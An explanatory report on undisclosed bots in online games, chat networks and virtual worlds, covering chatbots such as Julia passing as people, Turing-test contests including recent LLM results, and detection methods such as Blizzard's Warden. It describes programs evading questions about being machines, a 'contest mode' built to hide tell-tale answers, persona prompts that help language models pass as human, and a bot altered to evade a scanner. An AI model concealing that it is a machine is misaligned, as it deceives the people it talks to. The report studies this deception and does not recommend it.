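# Undisclosed bots in game worlds and chat networks, and what they tell us about AI agents in communities

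## What counts as an undisclosed bot, and where bots lived

An undisclosed bot is a program that takes part in an online game, chat network or virtual world through the kind of account or connection that people use, when the people dealing with it aren't told that this particular account is a program. Such bots have been logging in since about 1990. Some talked with strangers and some guarded chat channels. Many more killed the same monsters all night for gold that their owners sold for real money. Users grew fond of a few bots and hunted many others. The hosts (the companies, administrators and volunteers who run the platforms and can remove accounts) banned bots in some places, welcomed them in others, and sometimes went years without a rule. The old cases are newly relevant because programs built on large language models can now enter the same places.

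### Four settings

The oldest setting is the MUD, a text-based world that many users share at once. Roy Trubshaw, a student at Essex University, wrote the first in autumn 1978. His collaborator, Richard Bartle, recalled in *Early MUD history* (1990) that this version was little more than a series of connected locations where people could move and chat. In spring 1980, players from outside the university began to log in. A MUD user typed commands and read descriptions of the room, the names of those present, and what they said or did. The Mud Connector's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide that players kept for newcomers, lists chatting, puzzles and monster-infested areas among the attractions. TinyMUD, which dates from August 1989, began a more sociable family of MUDs in which users also built the rooms. MOOs, another variety, also gave users building tools.

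Internet Relay Chat, or IRC, is a system of linked servers used only for chat. Jarkko Oikarinen began it in late August 1988 for the users of OuluBox, a local bulletin board in Finland, and planned for around 100 people at a time. Ten years later the networks were carrying 20,000 or more, according to Undernet's *A Decade of Internet Relay Chat* (2021), the transcript of a birthday event held on IRC. A user chose a nickname of at most nine characters, joined a channel, and read and typed messages there. Whoever opened the channel became its operator, had an @ beside their nickname, and could remove others. *Internet Relay Chat Protocol* (Oikarinen and Reed, 1993) defined a client as "anything connecting to a server that is not another server", which covered both a person at a keyboard and a program running unattended.

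Massively multiplayer online games (MMOs) added graphics and economies shared by thousands of players. *Ultima Online* opened in 1997 and *World of Warcraft* in 2004. Each player steers a character through a landscape, completing tasks and collecting gold. A stronger character gets access to more of the game, as the American advocacy group Public Knowledge explains. Much of this is repetitive work that a program can do. The Legal Geeks' *Blizzard Bans Bots* (2015) recounts that by 2015, bots used to earn "honor points" had reportedly filled *World of Warcraft*'s player-against-player arenas, and the game's publisher, Blizzard, suspended 100,000 accounts.

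Virtual worlds are shared graphical spaces without a set goal. The main one in this report is *Second Life*, which Linden Lab opened in 2003. Its users, called residents, move avatars around, talk by text or voice, and trade goods and land in Linden dollars, which they can buy with real money. Opening an account is free, according to the guide *Second Life* from Australia's eSafety Commissioner, so even twenty extra avatars need not cost much.

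### What makes a program a bot

A bot is a program that acts through an account or connection of the kind people use, without a person directing each action. People closer to the events often meant more by the word. In the MUD players' guide, a bot logs in and "pretends to be a human being", so pretence is part of the meaning. Blizzard's licence agreement (2024) limits the term to automation that the company has not expressly authorised, so a program with permission would not be a bot. In *Bots Are Hot!*, published in *Wired*, Andrew Leonard (1996) complained that people were applying the word to spellcheckers and logon scripts, and held that real bots had personality. Among RuneScape players, "bot" can even mean the human who runs the program, according to RuneScape Wiki's *Macro*. The plainer definition has the advantage of leaving open whether anyone was deceived and whether the host minded.

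A non-player character differs from a bot in that the game itself presents it as a computer-controlled part of its world, such as a shopkeeper or a dragon, so players don't expect a person to be controlling it. The distinction is less clear in *Second Life*, where residents run shopkeepers and similar characters through ordinary accounts, a use that Second Life Wiki's *Bot* lists as allowed. Linden Lab's *Scripted Agent Policy* classes these characters as "scripted agents", the company's term for bots. Such a shopkeeper is a bot because it connects through an ordinary account, but it is undisclosed only if neither the setting nor a notice makes clear to visitors that no person is controlling it.

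Bots are harder to distinguish from macros and scripts. MUD players called someone a "cyborg" when the client, the program used to connect, did part of the work, such as greeting everyone who entered the room. According to Raph Koster's *A brief history of botting* (2008), players disliked bare Telnet, the plain text connection, and wrote better clients. These clients later gained triggers, which watched for a given text from the server and sent back a command. With triggers, a player could type "autohunt fisherman" and let the script walk the character to its prey, or have it heal any companion who got hurt. Koster, who later helped to design *Ultima Online*, first met that game's future lead programmer, Rick Delashmit, when Delashmit was playing three characters at once. Two were entirely scripted, including Mirror, who did back to people whatever they did to him.

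Those two were bots. Autohunt, used by someone who picks the fisherman and then fights him, is a tool. In between there is no natural break, and hosts have mostly drawn the line at whether a person is attending. The *Ultima Online* rules, which players quote in *Multi Clienting?*, a 2024 thread on the game's forum, require that anyone whose character is performing an action be able to respond to a Game Master, a member of staff who appears in the game. Sony Online Entertainment's 2004 terms for *Star Wars Galaxies*, reproduced in *Redefining and Addressing Unattended Gameplay*, forbade macros that would allow unattended play. The managers of one surviving MUD are stricter, and to my mind's eye of a suspicious administrator they have the better rule:

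 under Aardwolf's *Policies 7* (2024), a player who sits at the keyboard with another window open, while the character goes on collecting gains, is breaking the rule all the same. Being in the room is weak evidence of being in charge.

An account can also switch between human and bot control. TECFA, a unit at the University of Geneva, warned visitors to its MOO that when they talked to Daniel, they were sometimes talking to a LISP program connected to his character. Linden Lab allows for such switching by asking owners to declare accounts that operate "primarily" as scripted agents.

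An AI agent is a bot driven by a large language model or similar system that chooses its own steps towards a goal. Earlier bots mostly followed rules that a programmer had written, but older texts sometimes call them agents too. Foner (1993), in *What's An Agent, Anyway?*, required an agent to have, among other things, some autonomy from its user and a capacity for two-way discourse. He counted Julia, a TinyMUD bot that worked by simple pattern-matching, as an agent. Leonard (1996) could find no clear difference between agents and bots, except that "agent" sounded like marketing.

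### Logging in, or running on the server

Foner also recorded that MUD users distinguished a "client 'bot" from a "server 'bot". A client bot connects over the network as a player does. Its owner can write it in any language, run it on a machine in another city, and send copies to several MUDs at once. A server bot is part of the MUD's own software. Its author has to write it in whatever language that MUD provides and needs access to install it.

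*Internet Relay Chat* (2000), a description of the chat system's architecture by the IETF, the internet's standards body, separates "user clients" from "service clients". Services are typically automated programs with less access to the chat than users have, and sometimes more access to the servers' private data. *Automating Avatars in Second Life* (2010) distinguishes a bot that operates an avatar from one that consists of code attached to an object in the virtual world.

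Outside bots are the difficult case for disclosure because they need no one's permission and the host may not know how many there are. Engadget's *Peering Inside* (2008) reported that nobody, including Linden Lab, could determine the number of bots in *Second Life*. A bot could identify itself at login but did not have to, and some had biographies, partners and custom clothes like any resident.

### Degrees of disclosure

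Disclosure comes in degrees, which run roughly as follows:

1. Secret: the owner conceals the bot, and users have no particular reason to suspect one.
2. Known to exist but not marked: users know that there are bots about, but nothing shows which accounts they are.
3. Admitted when asked: anyone who puts the question to the bot gets a true answer.
4. Labelled: other users can see a mark on the account.
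5. Registered: the host keeps a list that ties each permitted bot to its owner.

Secret and unmarked bots are both undisclosed. So is a bot that admits what it is when asked, until someone asks. Bots on IRC in the 1990s were mostly known but unmarked. Regulars knew about Eggdrop, a popular channel-keeping program, but *About Eggdrop* (2010), by its developers, Eggheads, describes an IRC bot as "looking just like a normal user on the channel". Julia fell short of honest admission because it gave evasive answers about being a robot, though it would report its memory use on request.

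The top of the scale is less orderly than its numbering suggests, because a bot can be registered with the host without being labelled for users. In October 2009, Linden Lab added a setting that let owners declare an account a scripted agent. Nino (2009), in *Second Life users can flag accounts as bots, to no effect*, could not find out what the setting was for. The company first documented a flag in April 2023 that residents' own scripts could read, as Second Life Wiki's *AGENT AUTOMATED* shows. Linden Lab could therefore know about a declared bot that was still undisclosed to the resident standing next to it. Even the 2023 flag is a label mainly for people who run a detector script, and it has been applied to some human avatars by mistake.

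A declared status is also not a full register, which must link each bot to its owner. In *Revisions to the policy on scripted agents*, a resident writing as Bumping Pixels proposed that each bot be linked to its "botmaster's" main account and be unable to log in without one.

### Three hard cases

*Common bot confusion*, an undated page signed Karzan on a Finnish IRC server, defines a bot as a client set up to perform channel or message tasks by itself, "without human intervention". Karzan says an Eggdrop that sits quietly and gives out operator status only when a user requests it is "not necessarily a bot" and may pass for a remote-controlled client. It becomes a bot, by Karzan's definition, once it starts kicking people out automatically or removing operators' status after the connection between servers breaks.

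This is consistent if a request from any human counts as intervention. But the person asking does not direct the program the way a player directs a character; the owner decided beforehand how it would respond. If requests counted as intervention, a program that speaks only when spoken to would not be a bot either, and nor would half the famous bots in the history. The quiet Eggdrop is a well-behaved bot. Karzan's distinction between bots that an administrator can live with and those that abuse the server is useful, but it should have another name. Karzan is surely right that function matters more than software. Users who protested that they had "never run bots", only an ordinary client with a script, were running bots if the script did a bot's work.

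Phi was a person whom Foner knew offline. On a MUD called Space Madness, Phi's software tried to reconnect him every 144 seconds after a crash or network failure, and it got him back on before Xeglon, a bot. This put Phi in what players called the "'bot spot", the place in the user list for the longest-connected character, where they expected to find a program.

Taken literally, the definition makes Phi's reconnecting software a bot, since no one directed it each time it logged in. That seems wrong, because the talk and decisions that other players dealt with were Phi's own. The sensible test is who directs the actions that other users encounter, and by that test Phi was a person using a script. If the software had started answering for him, as the LISP program did for Daniel, he would have had a bot on his account for as long as it did so.

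The last case is a gold farmer who works without a program, gathering in-game money or goods by hand to sell for real money. A farmer who repeats the same circuit all day and never speaks looks exactly like a bot to a passing player, but is not one, because a person directs each action. Blizzard's licence has one clause against bots and another against gathering currency or items for sale outside the game, and this farmer breaks only the second. The *Ultima Online* requirement is less help here, since a human farmer who cannot read the Game Master's language might fail to respond.

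### Timeline

Nino reported the January 2010 change discussed below. Modemworld's *Scripted Agent Access control for Second Life regions* (2023) describes the control that Linden Lab gave landowners. "Traffic" is the total number of minutes that visitors spend on a piece of land in a day.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Autumn 1978 | Roy Trubshaw writes the first MUD at Essex University |
| August 1988 | Jarkko Oikarinen begins IRC |
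| August 1989 | The original TinyMUD appears |
| 8 January 1990 | Julia starts running on the network |
| About December 1993 | Eggdrop appears on IRC |
| 1997 to 2004 | *Ultima Online* (1997), *Second Life* (2003) and *World of Warcraft* (2004) open |
| October 2009 | Linden Lab lets owners declare an account a scripted agent |
| 20 January 2010 | Declared accounts stop counting towards *Second Life* traffic |
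| May 2015 | News of Blizzard's suspension of 100,000 *World of Warcraft* accounts for botting |
| March 2023 | *Second Life* region owners can refuse entry to registered bots; unregistered ones still get in |
| April 2023 | Residents' scripts can read the flag on a registered bot |

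## How simple programs passed as people

A bot passes when someone who isn't running a test takes it for a person. Julia, a TinyMUD bot that began running in January 1990, passed often enough to leave good records. Michael Mauldin of Carnegie Mellon University, known to MUD players as Fuzzy, wrote it in C and ran it on a workstation in Pittsburgh. Some players knew from the start that Julia was a bot, but others took it for a woman who was hard to talk to and very keen on ice hockey, even though the program was simple enough to explain in a few paragraphs.

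### How Julia answered

The program Julia first had to decide which lines to ignore, because the noisiest room it had measured on one MUD averaged 614 messages an hour. According to Foner, it tended to answer only if a line contained its name, if someone whispered to it or paged it from another room, or if the speaker had been talking to it very recently. The last rule amounted to a short memory of the conversation, since a player could continue without saying "Julia" every time. But even the best bots of the period generally couldn't follow a reference to something more than a couple of exchanges back.

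Julia then compared the line with a long series of text patterns. *A peek at Julia's implementation* (Foner, 1993) reproduces a sample from Colin, a related bot whose code was public and shared this part with Julia's. One pattern matches "are", "you" and "robot" in that order, with any text between them. Two dozen such patterns cover the ways of asking the bot whether it is a machine, combining three openings ("are you", "you are", "you be") with eight endings, including "a bot", "computer" and the fragment "simulati". If any of them matches, the program runs the code for that question. It doesn't analyze grammar, so a player who asked "Are you sure your brother isn't a robot?" would get the same reply as one who asked Julia whether she was a robot.

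ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in 1965 to imitate a psychotherapist, also worked by spotting words, and Foner judged Julia's parser barely more complicated. He was impressed instead by how Mauldin had grouped the things people most often say by the sort of answer they call for. Mauldin wrote a small stock of replies for each group, and Julia picked from it more or less at random. When Foner asked four times in a row who had written Julia, it replied "Why do you ask?", then that it didn't remember, then that the information was restricted, and finally "Fuzzy, of course". Julia's 2,058 entries of stored dialogue took up about three quarters of its memory.

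When Julia had nothing else to say, it very often talked about hockey. It could also cover a failure with an excuse that a person at a terminal might give, such as that the line had scrolled off the screen. It could not hide every failure. Foner asked what Julia was carrying, and it replied that it followed the Pittsburgh Penguins. When he offered it cake with glass shards, it said it adored cake.

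Julia often used jokes to evade questions about being a robot. *Invasion of the Internet Imposters*, a 1996 article in the magazine *Internet Underground*, includes part of a conversation that a MUD player named Robyn Kozierok had saved. When Kozierok asked whether Julia was human, it answered, "Is the Pope Polish?" The Pope at the time was Polish, so this meant yes. When she objected that Julia had once called itself a computer, the program displayed a message that Julia was offended.

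Julia also gave directions and carried messages, and a quick, exact answer to a request for information could make it seem less human. At a 1991 contest where judges tried to tell programs from people, a judge asked Julia's age. It replied 1 year and 10 months, which was true of the program. Mauldin therefore wrote a "contest mode" that turned off some of the informative answers and altered others. In a 1992 test, Julia first gave its age as 2 years and 6 months, then as 21 years and 6 months with contest mode on.

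Mauldin (1994) describes in *CHATTERBOTS, TINYMUDS, and the Turing Test* how he built the program and entered it for the prize. The work took four years and depended heavily on constant contact with TinyMUD players, who in effect supplied the list of things that people say.

### Barry

The fullest record of Julia passing as a person is a log that Mauldin gave to Foner, who published it in *A sociological look at muds, Julia, and those who interact with her* (Foner, 1993). A player whom Mauldin renamed Barry spent 13 days in July 1992 trying to seduce the program. The published log contains about half of their conversation and omits the more indecent proposals. Mauldin stressed that he had not adjusted Julia's replies from day to day to suit Barry's advances.

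Barry noticed almost at once how fast Julia replied, which was the main clue that it was a program. On 14 July he asked how it had answered so fast, and he asked again on the 19th, in capitals and with some swearing. Julia replied that its map didn't seem to be working. On the 20th he asked where Julia was in real life, and it gave the name of the room it was in, which was named after a robot user's guide. He then asked, "Are you synthetic", and Julia replied that it couldn't understand him. He went back to courting it, and a few lines later he asked, "Are you real or memorex", a reference to an advertisement for recording tape. Julia replied that it was as real as he was.

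The following day Julia used a stock line to ask whether it had convinced Barry yet that it was a computer. He guessed that it was real. Later that evening Julia told him that its topic was hockey and that the conversation would otherwise be boring. That line makes little sense on a MUD, but it makes good sense in the contest Mauldin was preparing Julia for. Barry turned it into an innuendo. He finally wrote that he gave up and that Julia was fake, and Julia answered, "That's what I can't tell you."

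On 22 July Barry asked a roomful of players whether Julia was "for real or what". One of them, KeyLime, told him that it was all macros. This was close to the truth, since Julia was a program, but people use macros too, so Barry could still believe that she was a woman who typed very little. Foner couldn't decide "whether Julia passed a Turing test here or Barry failed one".

A woman whom a stranger has pestered for nearly two weeks might well be curt, change the subject, claim not to have heard and refuse to say where she lives. The program was best at this kind of evasion, and Barry's approach made it the natural response, even though the replies look feeble on the page.

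### Lara and Robyn

Lara was new to a MUD called DruidMUCK and had met Julia only a few days before Foner interviewed her there. A mutual friend had told Lara that Foner was writing a paper about Julia, but not why. Foner took Lara to a quieter street in the MUD so that nobody would reveal that Julia was a bot.

Lara had already seen most of the evidence that Julia was a program. Julia wanted to talk about hockey but didn't know what the Stanley Cup was. A few days after their first talk, it asked Lara again whether she was a hockey fan. It was nearly always connected and seldom idle. Each of these could be explained without giving up the idea that Julia was human. Lara suggested that Julia might have been "just kidding around" about the Stanley Cup. She later wrote that she had tried to be sympathetic about Julia's poor social skills, had wondered whether Julia had a condition such as Down's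 syndrome, and had started to avoid Julia after a couple of meetings. Foner pointed out that Lara had missed out on a useful program because she took it for a boring person.

Lara eventually worked out for herself that Julia was a program. After the interview she talked to Julia for 30 or 40 minutes and realized within the first 5 or 10, when the questions began to repeat. She then confirmed it with someone who knew. Julia had repeated itself before, so the repetition alone can't explain why she realized this time. But Foner had since asked her about Julia and remarked that it was "kinda peculiar in various ways". Lara had also supplied sample dialogue for a similar program that a friend was writing, so she was in a good position to guess what Julia was once she had a reason to wonder. Foner's interview was meant to record what an unsuspecting person thought, but it probably helped make her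 suspicious.

She said the discovery made her feel fright, giddiness, excitement, curiosity, pride and sympathy. She tested Julia on one subject after another to satisfy herself that she was superior to it. When Foner asked how she would feel about a bot she could never detect, her answers included "hollow", "fake" and "out of control of the situation". She said she would want to know whether the other person was real. She would be cordial to a bot but wouldn't try to befriend it, because it couldn't become attached to her and the effort would be wasted.

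Robyn, apparently the same player whose transcript *Internet Underground* printed, knew Julia was a bot before they met. About half the players Robyn came across in two or three hours on the MUD warned her anyway. Foner first attributed this to the attention male players gave female characters, but players with female characters gave the same warning. He thought some of them may just have wanted to keep her from putting emotional energy into a machine.

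The warnings limit what one can conclude from the other two cases. Regulars knew that Julia was a bot, and a newcomer who talked to enough of them would soon find out. Julia passed as a person with people who had not yet heard, and Barry got his hint about macros only when he finally asked the room.

### Julia in front of judges

The New York businessman Hugh Loebner founded the Loebner Prize, a contest based on the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge converses by text with a person and a computer and tries to say which is which. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the first contest, held at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991, where Shieber was a referee. Ten judges without special knowledge of computers, recruited through a newspaper advertisement, each spent about seven minutes at each of eight terminals. Six terminals were run by programs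 and two by people. The judges ranked the terminals from least to most human and marked where they thought the programs ended and the people began.

The ten judges mistook a program for a human 8 times out of a possible 60. Five of those errors involved Joseph Weintraub's program, whose topic was "whimsical conversation". Two involved a program about troubled relationships, and one involved a simulated seven-year-old. All ten judges classed Julia, whose topic was small talk, as a computer.

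Mauldin did little better two years later, at the third contest, with a program that talked about pets. The eight judges were journalists this time, and each had two conversations at every terminal, one of ten minutes and one of eight. Education Week's *Focus on Technology* (1993) reproduced some of the transcripts. Mauldin's program claimed to own two cats, which went well enough, but it answered "Go on" when the judge then asked who we are to decide which animals have worth. It placed third of the three programs, according to Education Week's *Answers* (1994).

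The judges also mistook people for programs. In Boston, three of them decided that Cynthia Clay, who was answering questions on Shakespeare, was a computer, and at least one did so because they thought no human would know that much. In the third contest, five of the eight judges took the person discussing abortion for software, and two made the same mistake about the person discussing martial arts, who wrote slightly broken English and had asked what "succinct" meant. Players on a MUD would have taken Clay for a know-all and the person discussing martial arts for a foreigner.

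Julia failed in the contest, although it was in some ways an easier test than a chat. The organisers confined each conversation to one topic and forbade the judges to use "trickery or guile". When Shieber asked Weintraub how he would unmask his own program, Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, and then asking the same question several times. Both methods broke the contest's rules, but Barry was free to use either. The judges did have some advantages. They knew that at least two of the terminals were programs, they had real people to compare them with, and they had to reach a verdict, which nobody on a MUD has to do.

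Shieber's explanation of the winner's success also applies to Julia's successes outside the contest. He called it "PARRY's finesse", after an earlier program by Kenneth Colby that played a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read transcripts did no better than chance at telling PARRY from real patients, because people expect irrelevant and unresponsive answers from a paranoid patient. Nonsense from a "whimsical" program is likewise taken as whimsy. Small talk did not excuse such answers from Julia in Boston, but Barry's courtship of it did.

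### Two posters on Usenet

Two names from Usenet, the network of discussion groups that predates the web, often appear alongside Julia's. Both cases are much weaker evidence that a program passed as a person, for opposite reasons.

Mark V. Shaney posted to net.singles, a group for single people, in 1984. There is no doubt that he was a program. Rob Pike and Bruce Ellis ran him from Bell Labs, using code by Don Mitchell, after Pike had found that writing posts by hand for invented characters was too much work. The name is a pun on "Markov chain", the method that produced the text. The program read a large number of real posts and recorded which words followed each pair of words. To write, it took a pair and chose the next word at random, in proportion to how often that word had followed the pair in the source:

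P(next word | previous two words) = (times the three words occurred in that order) ÷ (times the pair occurred with a word after it)

The program then moved along by one word and repeated the step. A person had therefore written every three-word sequence in its output, but whole paragraphs wandered from presidential politics to dumplings.

The number of readers who believed in Mark is much less certain. Internet Underground reported that he fooled some of the group, including the occasional woman who thought she had found "a mystery man" or a lunatic. A. K. Dewdney, in his *Scientific American* column of June 1989, reported that some readers suspected satire and demanded that someone pull the plug, while others asked whether this was a secret artificial intelligence project. Those who asked about a secret project were more or less right. Dewdney guessed that a few readers may have thought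 Mark was a real and disturbed person.

Whether Serdar Argic was a bot is disputed. In early 1994, posts under this name appeared across Usenet in discussions that mentioned Turkey or Armenia, averaging over 100 a day. They denied the Armenian genocide, accused Armenians of massacring Turks, and insulted the people they replied to. Most observers concluded that a program was searching for keywords and replying with stored text. The best evidence for this is that messages about Thanksgiving turkey could trigger a reply. But some of the posts answered particular statements, which suggests that a person was involved in writing them.

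The posts and their volume are documented, and automation is a good inference from them, but who was responsible remains unproven. *Internet Underground* carried a claim that the Turkish secret service was paying the operator, but it rests on a single unnamed source. It is also unclear whether Argic passed as a person. The magazine described him as a program designed to fool people, yet readers usually called him a bot. If a fanatic was writing some of the posts himself, then Usenet readers sometimes made the same mistake as the Loebner judges and took a person for a machine.

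### What people expect and what the program can do

The cases so far suggest that passing depends on the audience's expectations as much as on the program. Mark Humphrys argued this using his own program, and his evidence is unusually direct because people with different expectations talked to the same program. As a student at University College Dublin, he wrote a version of ELIZA that swore, taunted users and asked about their love lives. It had no memory and responded only to the latest message. In February 1989 he set it up, under the name MGonz, to answer messages sent to his account on BITNET, a network that linked universities.

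*How my program passed the Turing Test* (Humphrys, 2008) describes a program that replied to messages sent to a student in Dublin. Friends who knew about the program had short, bland conversations with it. But on 2 May 1989, a stranger at Drake University in Iowa who didn't know about it talked to it for an hour and a half, growing steadily angrier. Humphrys gives surprise as the first reason the program passed as a person, since nobody who wrote to a student expected to reach a program. He concluded that the Loebner Prize was the wrong way to carry out Turing's test because everyone there expects machines.

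Like Barry, the stranger considered the right explanation and then dropped it. He told MGonz that it sounded like a robot that repeated everything, but then decided that it was a slow typist who kept a set of silly sayings ready on some sort of control. His explanation, like KeyLime's, was that a person was using a gadget that made them seem odd.

Simple arithmetic shows why this can be reasonable. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a bot is fifty times as likely as a person to ask the same question twice. A contest judge who thinks a terminal is equally likely to be run by a bot or a person should then put the chance of a bot at 98 per cent after seeing a repeated question. A MUD player who believes that one account in a thousand is a bot should put it at about 5 per cent, and look for another explanation. Their conclusions differ only because they began with different expectations.

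By the same calculation, expectation alone is unlikely to explain why players were fooled. A second, independent oddity of the same strength would raise the player's suspicion of a bot to about 71 per cent, and a third to 99. Barry had far more than three. Humphrys would attribute the rest to emotion. Questions about his sex life made the Iowa student boastful and defensive, and he was too busy defending himself to wonder who was asking. Privacy also helped, since no Loebner judge would talk like that in front of the other judges.

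The well-known cases are also a selective sample. Several people wrote to MGonz without knowing it was a program and backed off at once, so surprise alone wasn't enough to hold them. The student from Iowa and Barry are famous because they kept talking, and nobody counted the players who tried two lines on Julia and walked away. These cases show that a very simple program can pass with some people for a long time, but not how often that happens.

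An experiment could separate the two influences by not telling the judges that programs are involved. Techdirt's *The Other Turing Test?* (2005) describes a student experiment along these lines. The students told participants that they were talking either to a woman or to a man pretending to be one, and asked them to guess which. Some of the "women" were chatbots, but participants had been given reason to suspect only that they might be talking to a man.

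A program's abilities still matter when people expect to be talking to a program. A writer for Time showed Julia to two young daughters, who had heard that it was a program but found the exchange so lifelike that they decided somebody must be typing the answers. Much of this ability comes from the script rather than from intelligence. Jake Kaufman, who had a background in music, wrote a bot called Jenny18 that posed on IRC in 2001 and 2002 as a young woman interested in sexual chat, and many men responded enthusiastically. He told Humphrys that he had included 500 different versions of "Huh?" and "I don't understand", which helped Jenny18 avoid the kind of repetition that had given Julia away to Lara.

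A field study of the online action game *Korona:Nemesis*, with 312 players, gives better evidence that a program's own behaviour affects whether it passes as a person. When players drop out of a match, games often replace them with bots. In *Bot or Not?* (2020), Johannes Pfau, Jan David Smeddinck and Rainer Malaka used neural networks trained to imitate how the missing person played. The remaining players failed to detect these substitutes but did detect bots that followed conventional hand-written rules. Players had no more reason to expect one sort of substitute than the other, so the difference must come from how the bots played. The learned imitations did have two advantages, since each replaced someone the others already regarded as a person, and none had to hold a conversation.

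Language models have since passed as people in conversation too, even with judges who were trying to spot them. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had each judge exchange messages for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then pick the person. The judges knew that one of the two was a program, and blind guessing would have picked it half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 in 73 per cent of its games, significantly more often than they picked the real person, and Llama 3.1 in 56 per cent. They picked even ELIZA, a program from the 1960s included for comparison, in 23 per cent.

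Julia needed the advantage of talking to people like Barry and Lara, who had little reason to suspect a program. GPT-4.5 succeeded without that advantage, and would presumably do better still where nobody has been warned, as in the University of Zurich's undisclosed experiment on Reddit. Suspicion helps a judge only if the bot still does things that people don't. The judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, so the signs they relied on misled them more often than not.

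The script mattered here too. The two successful models had instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without those instructions, GPT-4.5 fell to 36 per cent and Llama to 38. The instructions gave the models a personality, roughly as hockey and bad temper had done for Julia.

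## How players and companies told bots from people

A MUD player who suspected that Julia was a program could check without talking to it. Typing WHO listed everyone connected, with how long each character had been on and how long it had been idle. An experienced player could often pick out the program from those two columns. In a list that Foner copied from DruidMUCK, Julia was in the "bot spot", having been on for three days and nineteen hours, longer than anyone else, and idle for only seven seconds. The next character had been on for two days but idle for three hours.

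Neither column is much evidence of a bot on its own. People leave terminals connected over a weekend, and anyone in the middle of a conversation has an idle time of a few seconds. But hardly anybody stays both connected and busy for nearly four days. Crashes strengthened this evidence, because bots generally tried to reconnect every few seconds and so got back on before people did. DruidMUCK had crashed a little less than four days before Foner made his copy, so Julia had been connected almost since the restart.

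The sign could mislead, as it did with Phi on Space Madness. Lucretia was listed just below him and the real bot, Xeglon. She had been connected for three days and fifteen hours and idle for nine minutes. Foner left readers to decide whether she was a bot, which is hard because nine minutes is a rather long idle time for a bot and three days is a very long connection for a person.

Speed and repetition were the other casual signs. They took longer to notice because someone had to interact with a suspected bot first. Barry had been talking to Julia for nearly two weeks before he complained to a roomful of players that it "says that same stuff every time".

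Mistakes of this kind did little harm on a MUD. Foner thought it hardly mattered whether a character was a bot until a player was about to put real effort into talking to it, and by then the conversation had often made the answer clear. A company that makes the same mistake may close a paying customer's account, so the commercial games needed a more reliable method than glancing at a list.

### Asking the suspect

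The obvious way to test a suspected bot is to question it. Foner thought that even the best programs of 1993 would fail if the conversation turned to current topics or slang. He also found a test by accident when he meant to ask Julia how many pennies he had but typed "who" instead of "how". Julia told him where nine other players had last been, whereas a person would have understood the question despite the typo. Questions like these would briefly puzzle an honest player and might offend them.

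Games can automate the questioning with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and very hard for programs. Chung, Park and colleagues (2013), in *A Behavior Analysis-Based Game Bot Detection Approach Considering Various Play Styles*, describe CAPTCHAs as widely used in MMOs and class them as a "repeated Turing test". A puzzle solved at login shows only that a person was there at login, so the game has to keep presenting puzzles to check who is playing hours later. These interrupt everyone, including the great majority who have done nothing wrong, and by 2013 some of the more advanced bots could already solve them.

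A visit from a game master is much more selective. The game master checks whether a person is at the keyboard, which is the concern of rules like those of *Ultima Online*, and disturbs only the suspect. The game master can still mistake a player who has briefly stepped away for a bot.

Paying staff to investigate suspected bots is expensive. *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (Callahan, 2010), a United States appeals court judgment, records Blizzard's claim that it received 465,000 complaints about *World of Warcraft* bots between December 2004 and March 2008. Blizzard was spending $940,000 a year on responding to them, or just under seven dollars for each of roughly 140,000 complaints a year, which would not buy much of a game master's time. The complaints also did little to identify the software, because players could see that a character behaved oddly but not what was running on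 its owner's computer. Both sides in the case agreed that Glider was the main bot in the game, yet only several thousand complaints named it.

### Looking inside the player's computer

Blizzard could tell bots from people in *World of Warcraft*. Michael Donnelly, a programmer who played the game, wrote a bot called Glider in March 2005 and began selling it that summer. It controlled the mouse and keyboard so that a character could keep fighting while its owner was away. In September 2005 Blizzard launched Warden, a system for finding unauthorised programs on players' machines.

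According to Callahan, Warden had two parts. One scanned the computer's working memory before the player connected and refused the connection if it found a bot. The other ran during play, repeatedly requesting portions of the game's code in memory and removing the player from the game if they contained patterns associated with known bots or cheats. The method resembles antivirus software and does not depend on a theory of how people play. It also works quickly, and Blizzard immediately used it to ban most of Glider's users.

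Donnelly's company then changed Glider, and after that Warden detected it only occasionally. A scanner like Warden looks for what its makers have already catalogued, so they have to update it each time the bot changes. Donnelly wrote in a November 2005 email that he wanted to make this work bad business for Blizzard, which had limited staff and did not want to risk "banning or crashing innocent customers".

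Warden intruded on the privacy of honest players. Greg Hoglund, a writer on software security, took the program apart in 2005 and watched what it did. Schneier's October 2005 post *Blizzard Entertainment Uses Spyware to Verify EULA Compliance* reproduces his account. (A EULA is an end-user licence agreement, the contract a player accepts on installing the game.) About every 15 seconds, Warden read the title bar of every open window, including those outside the game. Hoglund saw it pick up the email addresses of people he was messaging and the addresses of websites he had open. It converted each piece of text into a hash, a short code computed from the text, and compared the hash with a list of forbidden ones. It also opened every running program, including his email and the manager for his encryption keys.

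Hoglund's account goes well beyond Callahan's description of the part of Warden that ran in the background, which mentions only the game's own code. Hoglund is the better source on what Warden read in 2005. The judgment came five years later and concerned copyright and contract, so the court had little reason to list everything the program read.

EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, called Warden a massive invasion of privacy and answered three replies that it attributed to Blizzard:

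- *Warden collected no personal information.* EFF objected that players had only Blizzard's word for this. It added that looking is an intrusion even if one keeps nothing, and wondered how the company's executives would like strangers to search their homes and read their letters without taking notes.
- *Many other companies scanned for cheats.* EFF treated this as the excuse that every child tries on its mother.
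- *The contract disclosed the scanning.* EFF agreed that people should read contracts, but pointed out that companies know few people do, so a company could excuse almost any intrusion by mentioning it somewhere in the small print.

Blizzard's first reply is stronger than EFF acknowledged. If Warden compared hashes on the player's own machine, as Hoglund's account suggests, Blizzard did not need to receive the title of anybody's email. Hoglund also released a program, the Governor, that showed players what Warden was reading from other programs, so they did not have to take everything on trust. But they could not check what Blizzard might make Warden do next, because the company's servers sent a fresh copy of it while the game was running. Schneier thought Warden was fairly benign but worried about the next company to try the same thing.

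Scanning has another limit, which better privacy protection would not fix. It can detect a program, but that may not settle whether the player is doing anything objectionable. Donnelly's company argued that Glider let disabled people play, though the product's advertising recommended going to the cinema. A scanner cannot tell whether a disabled player is at the keyboard or the owner is out.

### Reading the play logs

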